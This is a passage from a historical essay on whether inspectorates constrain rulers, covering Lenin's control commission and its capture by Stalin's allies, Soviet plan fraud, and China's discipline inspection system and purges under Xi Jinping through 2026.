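Early in 1923 Vladimir Lenin, the founder of the Soviet state, designed a large body of inspectors to watch the country's leaders. He was gravely ill after two strokes and feared that the leadership would split. He wanted dozens of workers and peasants to read the leaders' papers and sit in on their meetings. The Communist Party adopted much of his plan that spring. Within a few years the inspectors were helping one part of the leadership to expel another, even though so large a body should have been harder to control than the audit offices that Pinochet and Sisi each brought into line by replacing one man.

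### Lenin's plan

Two control bodies already existed. The Workers' and Peasants' Inspectorate, often called Rabkrin, was a government department that checked the others. A decree of February 1920 established it, according to *Rabkrin Established*. Joseph Stalin headed it until 1922, the year he became the party's general secretary. The Central Control Commission, a small party body, dealt with misconduct by party members.

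Lenin thought the Inspectorate had no authority and that no institution was worse organised. In *How We Should Reorganise the Workers' and Peasants' Inspection* (1923), an article in *Pravda*, he proposed merging it with the Commission. The next party congress would elect 75 to 100 new Commission members, with the same vetting and rights as members of the Central Committee, which ran the party between congresses. The Inspectorate would shrink to three or four hundred well-paid specialists, who would assist the new members.

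Lenin proposed that a fixed number of Commission members attend meetings of the Politburo, the handful of leaders who took the main decisions. Except in emergencies, they would receive the papers at least a day beforehand. He wanted them to ask questions and check documents without letting anyone's authority, including the general secretary's, stop them. The Commission would also meet jointly with the Central Committee every two months. In a sequel that March, *Better Fewer, But Better* (1923), he added that candidates should sit exams and that inspectors might use tricks to catch officials out.

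Neither article bars Commission members from holding other posts, but the party's own arrangements for the Commission did restrict them. Getty (1997) explains in *Pragmatists and Puritans*, a history based partly on party archives, that nobody could sit on a control commission and a party committee at the same time. The party leadership wanted the inspectors to be free to investigate even members of the Central Committee.

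On paper, the inspectors would have autonomy and a broad remit. But they could only inspect and ask questions, because neither of Lenin's articles lets them block a decision or publish their findings. Lenin also wanted the head of the Inspectorate to direct all the Commission's members and, together with its presidium, to decide which of them attended the Politburo and which studied office management. Whoever chose the head could therefore keep troublesome members out of Politburo meetings.

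### How Stalin's allies took over the Commission

Lenin had a third stroke on 10 March 1923, six days after the second article appeared, and never returned to work. In April the party congress enlarged the Commission and joined it to the Inspectorate. Stalin's ally Valerian Kuibyshev headed both until 1926, when another ally, Sergo Ordzhonikidze, succeeded him. Getty describes the Commission's leaders in the 1920s as loyal Stalin supporters.

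Election by the party congress did little to keep the Central Control Commission independent of Stalin. As general secretary, he ran the office that assigned provincial party secretaries. Those secretaries had great influence over who went to the congress, where the delegates elected the Commission. All its members came through this one channel, which Stalin increasingly controlled. In Chile, by contrast, judges appointed by bodies other than the presidency cast the decisive votes against the junta's bills.

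The ban on holding two posts at once did not help much either. Ordzhonikidze gave up a junior seat on the Politburo when he took over the Commission, but he returned as a full member in 1930. Six of the 25 members of the Commission's last presidium moved up to the Central Committee in 1934, according to Getty. In the model by Li and colleagues, judges restrain a king under majority rule only if they cannot join his council later, but the Commission's senior members had good reason to hope for promotion.

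The Commission was supposed to be neutral in political disputes. But the party had banned organised factions in 1921, so Stalin's supporters could treat dissent as a breach of discipline, which the Commission handled. They punished dissenters at the joint meetings that Lenin had recommended partly to avoid a split. Getty counts thirteen such meetings in the 1920s, at which the Stalinists used the Commission's votes to increase their majority. Joint meetings removed Grigory Zinoviev and Leon Trotsky from the Politburo in 1926 and expelled both from the Central Committee in October 1927. The party expelled them the following month.

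A 1921 party rule required two-thirds of the votes at a joint meeting of the Central Committee and the Central Control Commission to expel a Central Committee member. In a hypothetical committee of 60, a leader with 36 votes has 60 per cent, which is too few. If 100 Commission members join the meeting and 90 of them follow him, he has 126 of 160 votes, or 79 per cent. Stalin's majority was already large by 1927, so he may not have needed the extra votes, but they let him present the expulsions as the verdict of a neutral body.

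The rank of the people the Commission punished makes it look more powerful than it was. They included Trotsky, who had led the Red Army, and Zinoviev, who had headed the Communist International, but the majority of the leadership wanted both men out. Nothing in Getty's account shows the Commission stopping Stalin from doing anything. It lost its ability to restrain top leaders when his allies took charge of it, within a few years of Lenin's articles, though the party did not abolish it until 1934.

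That year the party replaced it with a Party Control Commission under the Central Committee, while a separate Commission of Soviet Control took over the Inspectorate's work in government. Stalin told the congress that the old Commission's main task had been to prevent a split. With the opposition defeated, he said, the party needed a body to check whether officials carried out its decisions. Getty doubts that Stalin made the change to gain control, because he already dominated the old Commission and many of its senior people moved to the new ones. But the change removed the formal independence that a future opponent might have tried to use.

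The new body's statute kept much of the access Lenin had wanted. Its members could read the Politburo's minutes, and the heads of its working groups could attend Politburo meetings. But this access could not restrain Stalin because the people who had it answered to him.

### Moscow's inspectors and the provincial bosses

Getty thinks the real purpose of the 1934 change was to take inspection away from provincial party leaders. Party committees in effect chose the members of the local control commissions meant to check them. The Chinese Communist Party later had the same problem when it borrowed from the Soviet model. Citing the historian E. A. Rees's book on the Inspectorate, Getty writes that by the late 1920s the local commissions did little more than run errands for the committees.

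In 1933 the control bodies of the Western Region, around the city of Smolensk, handled over 29,000 complaints. The regional commission investigated about 8,000, and 49 per cent of those investigated lost their party membership. Control commissions also reversed between half and three-quarters of the expulsions that came to them on appeal. This work helped the victims of local officials, but a provincial first secretary could still steer investigations towards his opponents and away from his friends.

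From 1934 the Party Control Commission sent representatives to the regions who answered only to Moscow and could give binding orders to district party committees. One of them, Leonid Paparde, arrived in Smolensk in 1935 to watch Ivan Rumiantsev, who had run the region since 1929 and had a district named after him. Moscow judged Rumiantsev by the flax harvest and industrial output, so he hired capable people without asking much about their past. Paparde's success, by contrast, depended on how many offenders he found.

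The inspectors soon learned why local officials protected one another. An inspector from Ukraine told colleagues that a state farm director had sold 450 of the farm's pigs without permission, and that the district party committee, the district council and the prosecutor had all received pigs. Another inspector described farm managers who had orders to build but no materials. The supply office told them that a railway wagon held nails and glass, which they could have in return for meat, bread and money.

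Some inspectors got results. In 1935 the Central Committee publicly condemned Smolensk for botching a review of party membership, probably at the urging of Paparde's commission. After Saratov received a similar rebuke, its first secretary complained that the inspectors were becoming a second centre of power. Regional secretaries also had influence in Moscow, and in March 1936 a meeting of the Party Control Commission ordered its representatives to share their plans with the secretaries in advance. Nikolai Yezhov, by then the commission's head, told the representatives that criticising party organisations was not enough and that their job was to see that decisions were carried out.

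In June 1937 Stalin turned to the police. Lazar Kaganovich, the Party Control Commission's first chairman, went to Smolensk and supervised the arrest of Rumiantsev and nearly all the provincial leadership. Paparde became acting second secretary of the region, but the police arrested him the following January, and a court sentenced him to death after a fifteen-minute trial. By 1939 the party had put the remaining inspectors back under the regional committees, and new first secretaries were regaining the powers of the men Stalin had killed. The inspectorate had by then failed even to monitor Stalin's subordinates, and Getty concludes that Stalin could govern as he wanted only by force.

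### Why inspectors forgave fraud

The economy gave officials another reason to cover for one another. Every factory and farm had a plan, and a director who missed it by one percentage point could lose a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of his basic salary. Managers often reported goods that did not exist, a practice known as *pripiski*, or "add-ons". *Forging Success* (Harrison 2010) uses records from once-closed archives on 160 trials in 1946 and 1947, of which 59 have summaries, and on 101 party investigations of fraud between 1943 and 1962, of which 88 upheld the complaint.

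A manager could rarely lie about output on his own, because his customers would notice that the goods had not arrived. He had to persuade them to keep quiet, often in return for a favour or for help with their own plans. The local party secretary also had to report good results, so he had reason to help.

In August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met the month's plan, but it did not finish the work until 15 September. At the end of September it was 44 per cent short again. The provincial party secretary knew, but told the director to make up the difference by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had met 100.3 per cent of the plan, though it did not reach its target until nearly two weeks later. Meanwhile the minister congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers grumbled that they had not earned it, which probably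 exposed the false reports.

Farm officials used more elaborate methods. In 1960 the leaders of Ovruch, a district in Ukraine, issued receipts for 2,000 tonnes of potatoes that local farms would supposedly store until spring. The state purchasing office paid the farms 340 roubles a tonne. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms bought them back on paper at 700 roubles a tonne. The farms and the purchasing office both met their plans, but the farms lost 720,000 roubles and the cities of eastern Ukraine had no potatoes.

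Party investigators who uncovered such schemes were usually lenient. The frauds they examined cost the state an average of almost 1.7 million roubles, when the average monthly wage was between about 570 and 1,000 roubles. Four-fifths of the cases ended in a transfer to another post or a lesser penalty, and investigators considered prosecution in only about one in seven. Harrison found no link between the size of a fraud and its punishment.

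The courts were harsher, but only for a short time. A secret decree of July 1946 ordered them to punish false reporting more severely. Between October and January they convicted 242 of the 249 people they tried, and sentenced four to death. By the following spring, new cases had almost stopped. By contrast, Soviet courts jailed more than 300,000 people for six years or more in 1948 alone, after a new law on the theft of socialist property.

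Harrison also suggests that well-connected offenders escaped trial. The fifth of the population living closest to Moscow accounted for more than half of the party investigations but less than a tenth of the trials. This gap may be partly due to incomplete records, because the Russian justice ministry described only about a quarter of its 121 trials. His estimate of hidden fraud is also uncertain. He infers from the small number of trials with three to five defendants that rings of this size were best at avoiding detection, but the party files contain 34 cases of that size, not many fewer than the 39 with one or two offenders.

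Harrison attributes the leniency to the ruler's own interests. Experienced managers were hard to replace, especially after the killings of the late 1930s. Investigators often could not tell whether a manager had lied to enrich himself or to keep his factory running. Evidence of an old offence also gave a manager's superiors a hold over him. And punishing everyone who missed an impossible target would have meant admitting that the target was wrong.

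His model of the manager's choice shows why fraud was so hard to stamp out. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a manager must report 100 units. Producing x units puts a burden of x² on him in effort, and inventing d units puts a burden of 9d² on him in risk and favours. Producing all 100 honestly is a burden of 10,000, but producing 90 and inventing 10 is a burden of 8,100 + 900, or 9,000. If the burden of lying rises to 19d², he invents only 5. If a bad harvest raises the burden of production by half, while that of lying stays at 9d², he invents about 14. Some lying is always worthwhile, because inventing the first unit is less of a burden than producing the hundredth.

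The model explains everyday fraud better than it explains the waves of fraud in the party records, which had no obvious economic trigger. Harrison suspects that managers copied one another. The largest wave came after Nikita Khrushchev promised in the late 1950s to match American meat consumption. He endorsed ambitious promises by Aleksei Larionov, party leader of Ryazan province. Officials then slaughtered breeding stock and counted the same meat more than once as it circulated between provinces. The scandal broke in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself. That year the party's control committee admitted that it had given too little attention to warnings about false reporting on farms.

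Employees were best placed to warn the leadership, but Nicholas Lampert, whose research Harrison cites, found that those who reported their bosses commonly faced retaliation and that the authorities often failed to protect them. Informants could remain under the authority of the person they had accused even if the ruler praised them.

### Why the agencies kept changing

Soviet leaders reorganised their inspectorates about once a decade. The list below leaves out the party's own control body, which continued after 1934 under slightly different names.

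| Years | State control body | Notable heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–34 | Workers' and Peasants' Inspectorate, joined to the party's Commission from 1923 | Stalin, Kuibyshev, Ordzhonikidze |
| 1934–40 | Commission of Soviet Control | Kuibyshev |
| 1940–57 | State Control, a full ministry | Lev Mekhlis, Vyacheslav Molotov |
| 1957–62 | Commission of Soviet Control | Georgy Enyutin |
| 1962–65 | Party-State Control Committee | Alexander Shelepin |
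| From 1965 | People's Control | Pavel Kovanov |

One explanation is that the agencies did not work, so each new leader or crisis led to another attempt. This fits Stalin's 1934 speech, in which he blamed nine-tenths of the party's failures on poor checking. It also fits the long record of forgiven fraud, some of it committed while Mekhlis, a former secretary of Stalin's, ran State Control. But an inspectorate could also lose power because it got in the way. According to the historian Nick Baron, the 1934 congress dissolved the Inspectorate to strengthen the economic ministries. Two years later Moscow restrained the party's regional inspectors because they caused too much trouble for local secretaries.

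Another explanation is that leaders feared their own inspectors. *How Much Control is Enough* (Markevich 2011) found that Stalin deliberately limited the size of the control system several times and encouraged whistle-blowing to save money. Concerns about inspectors' loyalty helped increase the number of agencies, presumably because several could watch one another. Markevich's earlier working paper of the same title adds that Stalin had to weigh the risk of a "chaos of orders" from parallel centres of power. A factory director who received contradictory instructions from his minister and an inspector might obey neither, even if both were loyal to Stalin.

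There is little sign that anyone used a control agency as a base against Stalin. Yezhov is the most plausible candidate, since he ran both the Party Control Commission and the secret police from September 1936. Stalin removed him from the police in late 1938. But Getty notes that the Commission had already faded from view by late 1937, when Yezhov was at the height of his power, and thinks the chaos of the terror is a more likely cause of its decline.

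The evidence that a control agency could serve as a rival's power base is stronger for the years after Stalin's death. Molotov, minister of state control from 1956, joined an attempt to depose Khrushchev in June 1957. He lost his post, and the government abolished the ministry that summer. But Molotov's influence came mostly from his decades in the Soviet leadership, and Khrushchev was reorganising the whole economic administration that year.

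In 1962 Khrushchev created the Party-State Control Committee, which could inspect both party and government bodies, and put Shelepin, a former head of the secret police, in charge of it. Khrushchev also made him a party secretary and a deputy prime minister. In October 1964 Shelepin helped to overthrow Khrushchev, and he soon gained a seat in the top leadership. Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues dissolved the committee in December 1965 and took away Shelepin's government post.

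Ineffectiveness and obstruction account for most of the changes to control agencies under Stalin, while fear of a rival best explains the change in 1965. These problems are connected because an inspector needs a powerful patron in Moscow to overrule a provincial party secretary, and that patron gains a national network of informants and a store of damaging files. Brezhnev's solution was People's Control, which recruited millions of volunteers to check factories, farms and shops but had no authority over the party. It outlasted every earlier state inspectorate, perhaps because rivals could not use it to replace him.

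## Does China's discipline inspection system constrain its leaders?

Unlike Brezhnev's People's Control, the Chinese Communist Party's inspectors, headed by the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, have authority over almost every official in the country and answer to the party's top leaders. In October 2026 the party confirmed the expulsion of Zhang Youxia, who had been China's highest-ranking general until that January. But the Soviet commission also looked strong because it targeted high-ranking people, and Stalin's allies were running it at the time.

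### A commission that Mao did without

The party elected its first control commission in 1927, modeled on the Soviet one. After winning the civil war in 1949, it created a Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which it replaced in 1955 with a Central Control Commission. Each party committee led the inspectors at its own level, so an inspector had almost nobody to turn to if the committee itself broke the rules.

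Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, partly to purge officials he distrusted, and he did not need the control commission to do it. A special group under his allies compiled the case against Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, and the Central Committee expelled him in October 1968. The 1969 party constitution omitted the control commission. Deng Xiaoping and other survivors restored the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection in December 1978, under the veteran economic planner Chen Yun. Its early work included clearing people whom Mao's allies had framed, among them Liu, who had died in custody.

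### Two masters

Since the early 1980s local inspectors have worked under dual leadership, in which a city's discipline commission answers to both the city's party committee and the provincial discipline commission. For a long time the city committee had more influence. The chief inspector sat on the committee he was supposed to watch, and its secretary had a large say over his budget, staff and next job. If a contractor wrote to him that the secretary's brother was winning every building contract, pursuing the complaint could have hurt his career. Officials had a saying that supervision from above was too distant, from colleagues too soft and from below too difficult.

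Global Anticorruption Blog's *Twelve Years Later, Did China's Sweeping Anticorruption Campaign Deliver?* describes how Xi Jinping gave the commission more power and more staff after he became the party's general secretary in November 2012. A party decision of November 2013 told local inspectors to report leads and cases to the commission above them at the same time as to their own party committee. It also gave the higher commission the main say in nominating local chief inspectors. A city's party secretary could no longer suppress an accusation just by telling his inspector to drop it, because the provincial commission would already have the report.

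Central inspection tours bypass local inspectors. A team from Beijing spends weeks in a province, ministry or state company, collects complaints, interviews officials in private and reports to the centre. The party had sent out such teams for years, but from 2013 it changed their leaders and destinations each round so that nobody could cultivate them. By 2017 they had visited all 277 organisations on their list, and the commission credited them with more than 60 per cent of the leads behind its own cases. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, these tours are police patrols, but they also make it safer for people to raise an alarm. *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign* (Lorentzen and Lu, 2018) cites a study which found that after surprise visits, cities registered fewer new cars and fewer new property and construction firms.

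In March 2018 the legislature created the National Supervisory Commission, which shares its offices and staff with the party's commission. The change extended inspection to everyone who exercises public power, including judges, managers of state hospitals and officials outside the party. It also gave detention by inspectors a legal basis. They can hold a suspect without access to a lawyer for three months, and for three more if necessary. A revision in force since June 2025 allows another two months if the suspect faces ten years or more in prison. City and county inspectors need approval from the level above before they detain anyone. Inspectors detained 38,000 people in 2024.

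### From a blog post to a life sentence

On 6 December 2012 Luo Changping, a deputy editor of the business magazine *Caijing*, used the social network Weibo to accuse Liu Tienan of corrupt dealings with a businessman and of faking a degree. Liu headed the National Energy Administration and was a deputy head of the ministry that approved large industrial projects. His agency's press office called the accusations slander. Lorentzen and Lu write that Chinese journalists normally leave officials of this rank, known as "tigers", alone until the party has condemned them.

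The central commission announced an inquiry in May 2013. Lorentzen and Lu explain that in cases like this, inspectors detain the official before any prosecutor is involved, and he cannot contact colleagues, relatives or a lawyer. They usually have enough evidence to convince themselves of his guilt before they detain him. The party expelled Liu that August, before his case went to prosecutors. A court tried him in September 2014 and sentenced him to life in prison that December for taking bribes of 35.58 million yuan, about $6 million, much of it through his son.

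The process took two years, and the case reached the judges last. Lorentzen and Lu found no announced inquiry from the campaign's first three years that ended in dropped charges or an acquittal. *Caijing* moved Luo, who had made the accusation, out of his editorial job in late 2013. Years later a court jailed him for seven months over a post that mocked Chinese soldiers who died in the Korean War.

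### Who approves an inquiry

Inspectors can make preliminary checks of many officials on their own authority. Under rules the party issued at the end of 2018, they need the approval of the party secretary at their own level to open a formal case. They also need that approval for a preliminary check if the suspect is the party chief of the level below.

| Suspect | Who investigates | Who approves a formal case |
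|---|---|---|
| Head of a township | County commission | County party secretary |
| Mayor of an ordinary city | Provincial commission | Provincial party secretary |
| Governor, minister or member of the Central Committee | Central commission | The party's central leadership |
| Senior general | The armed forces' own discipline commission | The Central Military Commission and the party's central leadership |
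| General secretary | Central commission, in principle | The leadership that he heads |

For the highest officials, the central leadership means the Politburo or its Standing Committee, the handful of people at the top. In December 2013 the Standing Committee heard a report on Zhou Yongkang, a recently retired member who had run the police and courts, and authorised a preliminary check. It approved a formal case in July 2014. According to Lorentzen and Lu, Zhou was the first current or former member of the committee to be formally charged with corruption.

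Expelling a member of the Central Committee takes a two-thirds vote of the whole committee. Between meetings, the Politburo decides and the committee later confirms the decision. This resembles the Soviet rule of 1921, except that Chinese inspectors have no vote. They attended the October 2026 meeting "in a non-voting capacity", according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026).

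### The campaign in 2025 and 2026

*前三季度全国纪检监察机关处分68万人* (Dong and Sun, 2026), a Xinhua report, gives official figures for the first nine months of 2026. Inspectors received 3.5 million letters, visits and calls, including 847,000 accusations. They opened 800,000 cases and punished 680,000 people.

| Rank | Cases opened | People punished |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial or ministerial level and above | 73 | 105 |
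| Bureau level, such as a mayor | 4,203 | 3,680 |
| County level | 34,000 | 28,000 |
| Township level | 114,000 | 92,000 |
| Ordinary officials | not given | 89,000 |
| Villages, companies and others | not given | 467,000 |

The two columns cover partly different people, because many cases run from one year into the next. More than two-thirds of those punished worked in villages, companies and similar places, and about one in 6,500 held provincial rank or higher. Most penalties were also mild. Inspectors recorded 1.385 million criticisms and penalties. Half were in the lightest category, which covers warnings and talks, and 4 per cent were in the category for grave offences and suspected crimes. Zhang Fuhai, a deputy secretary of the commission, told reporters that it had punished almost 8 million people since late 2012, including 963 senior officials, according to Freedom Bunker's *Turning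 The Knife Inward* (2026).

Within the armed forces, the campaign has hit the highest ranks hardest. In October 2025 the party expelled nine generals, including He Weidong, one of two vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, which commands the military. Știrile ProTV reported in *China a lansat o anchetă împotriva celui mai important general al țării* that he was the first serving officer to lose that post since 1967. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced an inquiry into the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that such removals served partly to ensure loyalty to Xi (*China's top general under investigation in latest military purge*, 2026).

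CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026) reported that the two men lost their seats on the military commission in August. On 21 September the Politburo approved their expulsion from the party. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported that the armed forces' inspectors had opened the inquiry with the approval of the party's Central Committee and of the military commission, which Xi chairs. The inspectors accused the two men of forming cliques, disloyalty to the party and taking huge bribes for help with promotions. The case then went to military prosecutors, and the Central Committee confirmed the expulsions at the end of October.

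The Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 people at that meeting, 16 of them military men. Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri* (2026), which relays the BBC, put the total for Xi's third term at 51, compared with 35 in his first term and five in his second. Only 279 of the 376 members and alternates who took their seats in 2022 attended.

Five of the seven men on the Central Military Commission in 2022 are no longer members, The Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command* reported. Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had run the military's anti-corruption work, remain. Zhang Shengmin joined the Politburo at the October meeting as its only military officer, according to the Guardian. His rise, like the promotions from the Soviet commission to the Central Committee, shows other inspectors that loyal service can be rewarded.

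### Corruption or faction?

According to the journal China Leadership Monitor, many commentators believe that Xi has used the campaign to remove rivals. The party says the campaign punishes corruption. Lorentzen and Lu tested both claims on the campaign's first three years, from late 2012 to 2015.

They first used party documents and Chinese press reports to map the connections among more than 1,000 fallen officials. The most central were Zhou Yongkang; Ling Jihua, a close adviser to the previous general secretary; and Su Rong, a former party chief of Jiangxi province. Bo Xilai, the party chief of Chongqing and the man most likely to have challenged Xi, ranked only 49th. Lorentzen and Lu read this as evidence against a purge of rivals, since few of Bo's associates had fallen. But Bo lost his post in March 2012, and their list begins that November, so it may miss people who fell with him.

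They then examined promotions before the campaign, using 549 terms served by mayors and city party secretaries between 2006 and 2012. In most of China, officials were more likely to be promoted if their city's economy had grown well or they had worked in a provincial general office. Neither helped in Sichuan, Shanxi and Jiangxi, the provinces where the three men had most influence.

| What went with a city leader's promotion | Most provinces | Sichuan, Shanxi and Jiangxi |
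|---|---|---|
| Earlier work in the provincial general office | 21 points more likely | 35 points less likely |
| One extra point of growth relative to other cities in the province | 2 points more likely | 6 points less likely |
| One more colleague later indicted for corruption | no clear effect | 6 to 7 points more likely |

Officials promoted without either qualification were also more likely to be indicted later. Having both a promotion and a weak record added 12 or 13 percentage points to the risk of indictment, beyond what each would predict separately, though this estimate is only just statistically significant. About 11 per cent of city leaders in the sample were indicted.

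The weak point is that Lorentzen and Lu measured corruption by counting indictments, and the people running the campaign decided whom to indict. If Xi had gone after the three men's networks for political reasons, their provinces would look corrupt by this measure whether or not they were. As an independent check, Lorentzen and Lu used a World Bank survey of 2,700 firms from 2012, before the campaign. Cities where firms complained more about corruption, courts and permits later had more indictments. But the survey covered just 23 cities, and only one of them had strong links to any of the three men.

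There is evidence that ties to Xi protected officials. Lorentzen and Lu examined 322 top provincial leaders who were in office in 2012. Of these, 27 came under investigation, and none of the 27 shared a home province, university or workplace with Xi. If such ties had made no difference, the chance of this result would have been 3.4 per cent. Ties to the other six members of the Standing Committee gave no protection, although earlier research had found that connections to the committee protected officials in previous crackdowns. Xi's associates might have been more honest than other officials, but it would be odd if that were true of his associates alone.

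Politics had shaped such campaigns before Xi. In *Weapons of the Powerful*, Zhu and Zhang (2016) studied changes of provincial leadership and argued that new leaders use investigations against their rivals' supporters, much as parties in a democracy accuse one another of corruption before an election. They estimated that competition between incumbents and their predecessors raised the number of investigations of senior officials by up to 20 per cent, and found a similar pattern in anti-corruption propaganda. They concluded that these campaigns tend to be selective, arbitrary and biased towards a faction.

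These findings are compatible. If, hypothetically, 500 of a province's 1,000 senior officials took bribes and inspectors had time for 50 cases, all 50 people they caught could be both guilty and rivals of the governor. Proof of guilt therefore doesn't show why inspectors chose one guilty official over another. The party's own language also links the two motives. In *The Rise and Fall of Ruling Oligarchs*, Zhu (2022) examined the party's new term "political corruption", which she applied to leaders who used office to build fortunes and then had to defend both their money and their power. The charges against Zhang Youxia similarly combine bribery with forming cliques.

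Among newer studies, *Decline of Factions* calls the campaign a broad purge and argues that officials below the top have no reliable way to guess its purpose, which greatly affects their decisions. Qian and Tang, in *Campaign-style Personnel Management*, found that between 2013 and 2020 the campaign changed how much weight provinces gave to local ties when choosing city leaders. A central leadership that wants fewer local cliques would hope for such a change.

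Ties to Xi no longer protect people whom Xi himself doubts, which complicates Lorentzen and Lu's finding that such ties protect officials. Their data stop in 2015 and leave out the military. Zhang Youxia, a general whose family had known Xi's since the revolution, has fallen, as has Miao Hua, an admiral reputed to be Xi's ally.

### What the public concluded

Xi justified the campaign in 2014 by saying that people hate corruption most and that the party had to fight it to win their support. Wang and Dickson (2021), in *How Corruption Investigations Undermine Regime Support*, tested whether the campaign had won support. They surveyed 3,874 people in 2010 and another 4,128 in 2014, in the same 49 cities and districts, and asked them to rate their support for the central party from 0 to 10. They then compared the change in support in provinces with many investigations to the change in provinces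 with few.

Every 200 investigations in a province were associated with a 0.4-point fall in support for the party, from an average of about 8. This implies a fall of nearly 0.8 points in Guangdong and Sichuan, which had nearly 400 investigations each. Support had followed similar trends in provinces with more and fewer investigations between 2008 and 2010, before the campaign, which makes it more likely that the investigations caused the fall. Wang and Dickson think support fell because people learned how corrupt their officials were. It fell only among those who had thought officials honest, and it fell more among people who followed political news more closely.

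The study measures the effect of more investigations compared with fewer, two years into the campaign, so it cannot show what would have happened with no campaign. Wang and Dickson allow that a long campaign might eventually raise support. People may also hide their opinions from interviewers, although there was no sign that the campaign had changed how afraid respondents were. If the result is right, the campaign has lost Xi some of the goodwill it was meant to earn. His willingness to continue suggests that he values its effects inside the party more.

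### The advantage of an unconstrained leader

Carothers (2020), in *Taking Authoritarian Anti-Corruption Reform Seriously*, disputes the common view that autocrats never seriously fight corruption. He counted at least 25 substantial efforts by authoritarian regimes in recent decades and judged nine of them successful. South Korea and Taiwan both had such reforms under dictatorship. The successful rulers relied on authoritarian methods rather than independent courts or a free press, and they often strengthened their regimes in the process.

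Carothers argues that anti-corruption drives work best when nobody can restrain the leader. A ruler who needs local bosses to deliver votes in half-free elections, or who must bargain with colleagues over each arrest, has to spare the people he depends on. A ruler without such partners can punish anyone. But he must also want to reduce corruption and have officials capable of doing it, and many unconstrained dictators have preferred to steal. Nine successful drives are also too few to settle the question.

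If Carothers is right, a ruler can reduce corruption among his subordinates without any check on himself, and may find it easier without one. The lack of a check also lets him exempt his friends, as Xi seems to have done in the first three years of his anti-corruption campaign.

### Inspecting the inspectors

The commission set up an office in 2014 to investigate its own staff. In 2023, by its own count, inspectors across the country opened almost 9,000 cases against colleagues, punished about 7,800 and sent 474 to prosecutors. Dong Hong, who had led central inspection teams, received a suspended death sentence in 2022 for taking bribes worth more than 460 million yuan. In October 2026 the Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of Liu Jianchao, who had once run the commission's hunt for corrupt officials who fled abroad.

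These cases show that inspectors are worth bribing and that the commission sometimes catches those who take bribes. Nobody outside the commission can check how many it misses, because its internal office reports to its own leaders. The head of the commission normally sits on the Politburo Standing Committee under the general secretary, Xi Jinping, who has no inspector above him.

### Software that finds suspects

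Inspectors increasingly search government databases for suspects. For example, a program can compare the list of families receiving poverty relief with car registrations and pick out a village head whose cousin receives relief but owns a new car. After the October 2026 meeting, the commission promised to "leverage technology" further, according to Freedom Bunker.

In February 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported on a more ambitious system called Zero Trust, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed with party inspectors. It could draw on more than 150 official databases to compare an official's assets, family links and work decisions. It was on trial in 30 counties and cities, about 1 per cent of the country, and had identified 8,721 officials. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Several local governments, including Mayang county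 in Hunan, had already dropped the system. One researcher on the project suggested that officials were uncomfortable with the technology.

Fear of exposure is an obvious explanation, but the risk of flagging innocent people could be a legitimate one. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 of 100,000 officials were corrupt, and the software flagged 90 per cent of them and 2 per cent of the honest ones, it would list 900 guilty people and 1,980 innocent ones. According to the newspaper, Zero Trust could not explain well why it flagged someone, so inspectors would have had to examine all 2,880 cases by hand.

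Software might make selective enforcement harder to hide, because it produces a list of suspects before anybody decides whom to spare. But the inspectors choose its data and decide which suspects to pursue. If they train it on past cases that left out one leader's friends, it may learn to leave them out too.

### Local leaders, national leaders and the general secretary

The system now binds local leaders fairly tightly to the centre. About one in twelve of the top provincial leaders of 2012 came under investigation within three years, based on Lorentzen and Lu's figures. A mayor can no longer rely on his own inspector to keep quiet, and he cannot choose the team Beijing sends. Local leaders still have some protection, because county and city party secretaries must approve formal cases against many of their own subordinates. The inspectors monitor local leaders on the centre's behalf and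 enforce what it wants.

Any national leader can fall, as Zhou Yongkang, He Weidong and Zhang Youxia did, but only if the leadership above or around them approves. In earlier crackdowns, several Standing Committee members could protect their followers from the commission. These leaders limited one another, as Chile's commanders did, but in China the effect was to shelter corrupt clients. After 2012, only Xi could still offer effective protection. The commission became more effective against national leaders because power at the top of the party was shared less, and there is no public case in which it pursued one of them against the general secretary's wishes.

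Nothing suggests that the discipline inspection system constrains the general secretary. Hu Yaobang lost that post in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, but Deng Xiaoping and other party elders made both decisions. Under rules from 2016, Central Committee members can send signed complaints about a Politburo member to the Politburo Standing Committee or to the leaders of the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection. A complaint about Xi would therefore reach people who work under him. In June 2012 Bloomberg reported that Xi's relatives held large business interests, though it traced none of them to Xi, his wife or his daughter and found no sign of wrongdoing by him. The commission has never announced an inquiry into the matter, but its silence, like a court's, doesn't show whether it constrains him.

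In March 2018 the legislature amended China's constitution to establish the National Supervisory Commission. The same amendments removed the two-term limit on the presidency, which Xi also holds.

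## Did inspectors tell rulers about the rulers' own mistakes?

An inspector who could never investigate China's general secretary might still tell him that one of his policies was failing. This might let him correct the mistake, but it would not constrain him.

Inspectorates exist to find errors of execution, in which a subordinate departs from the ruler's policy, as when a county chief collects twice the permitted levy. They find these errors by comparing an official's actions with his orders. This method does not detect errors of policy, in which subordinates do as the ruler asked and the result is bad, for instance because the permitted levy is already more than farmers can pay.

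A ruler's policy mistake also tends to look like an official's failure to carry out the policy. Suppose a ruler orders each district to deliver 100 tonnes of grain, and a district that has harvested only 90 delivers 60 so that its people can eat. An inspector will correctly find a shortfall of 40 tonnes and an official who disobeyed. He will report that the target was impossible only if he looks beyond his instructions and dares to tell the ruler. Soviet investigators who excused fraud by factory managers avoided this problem by punishing hardly anyone, but this left the targets unchanged.

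### Why inspectors agree with the ruler

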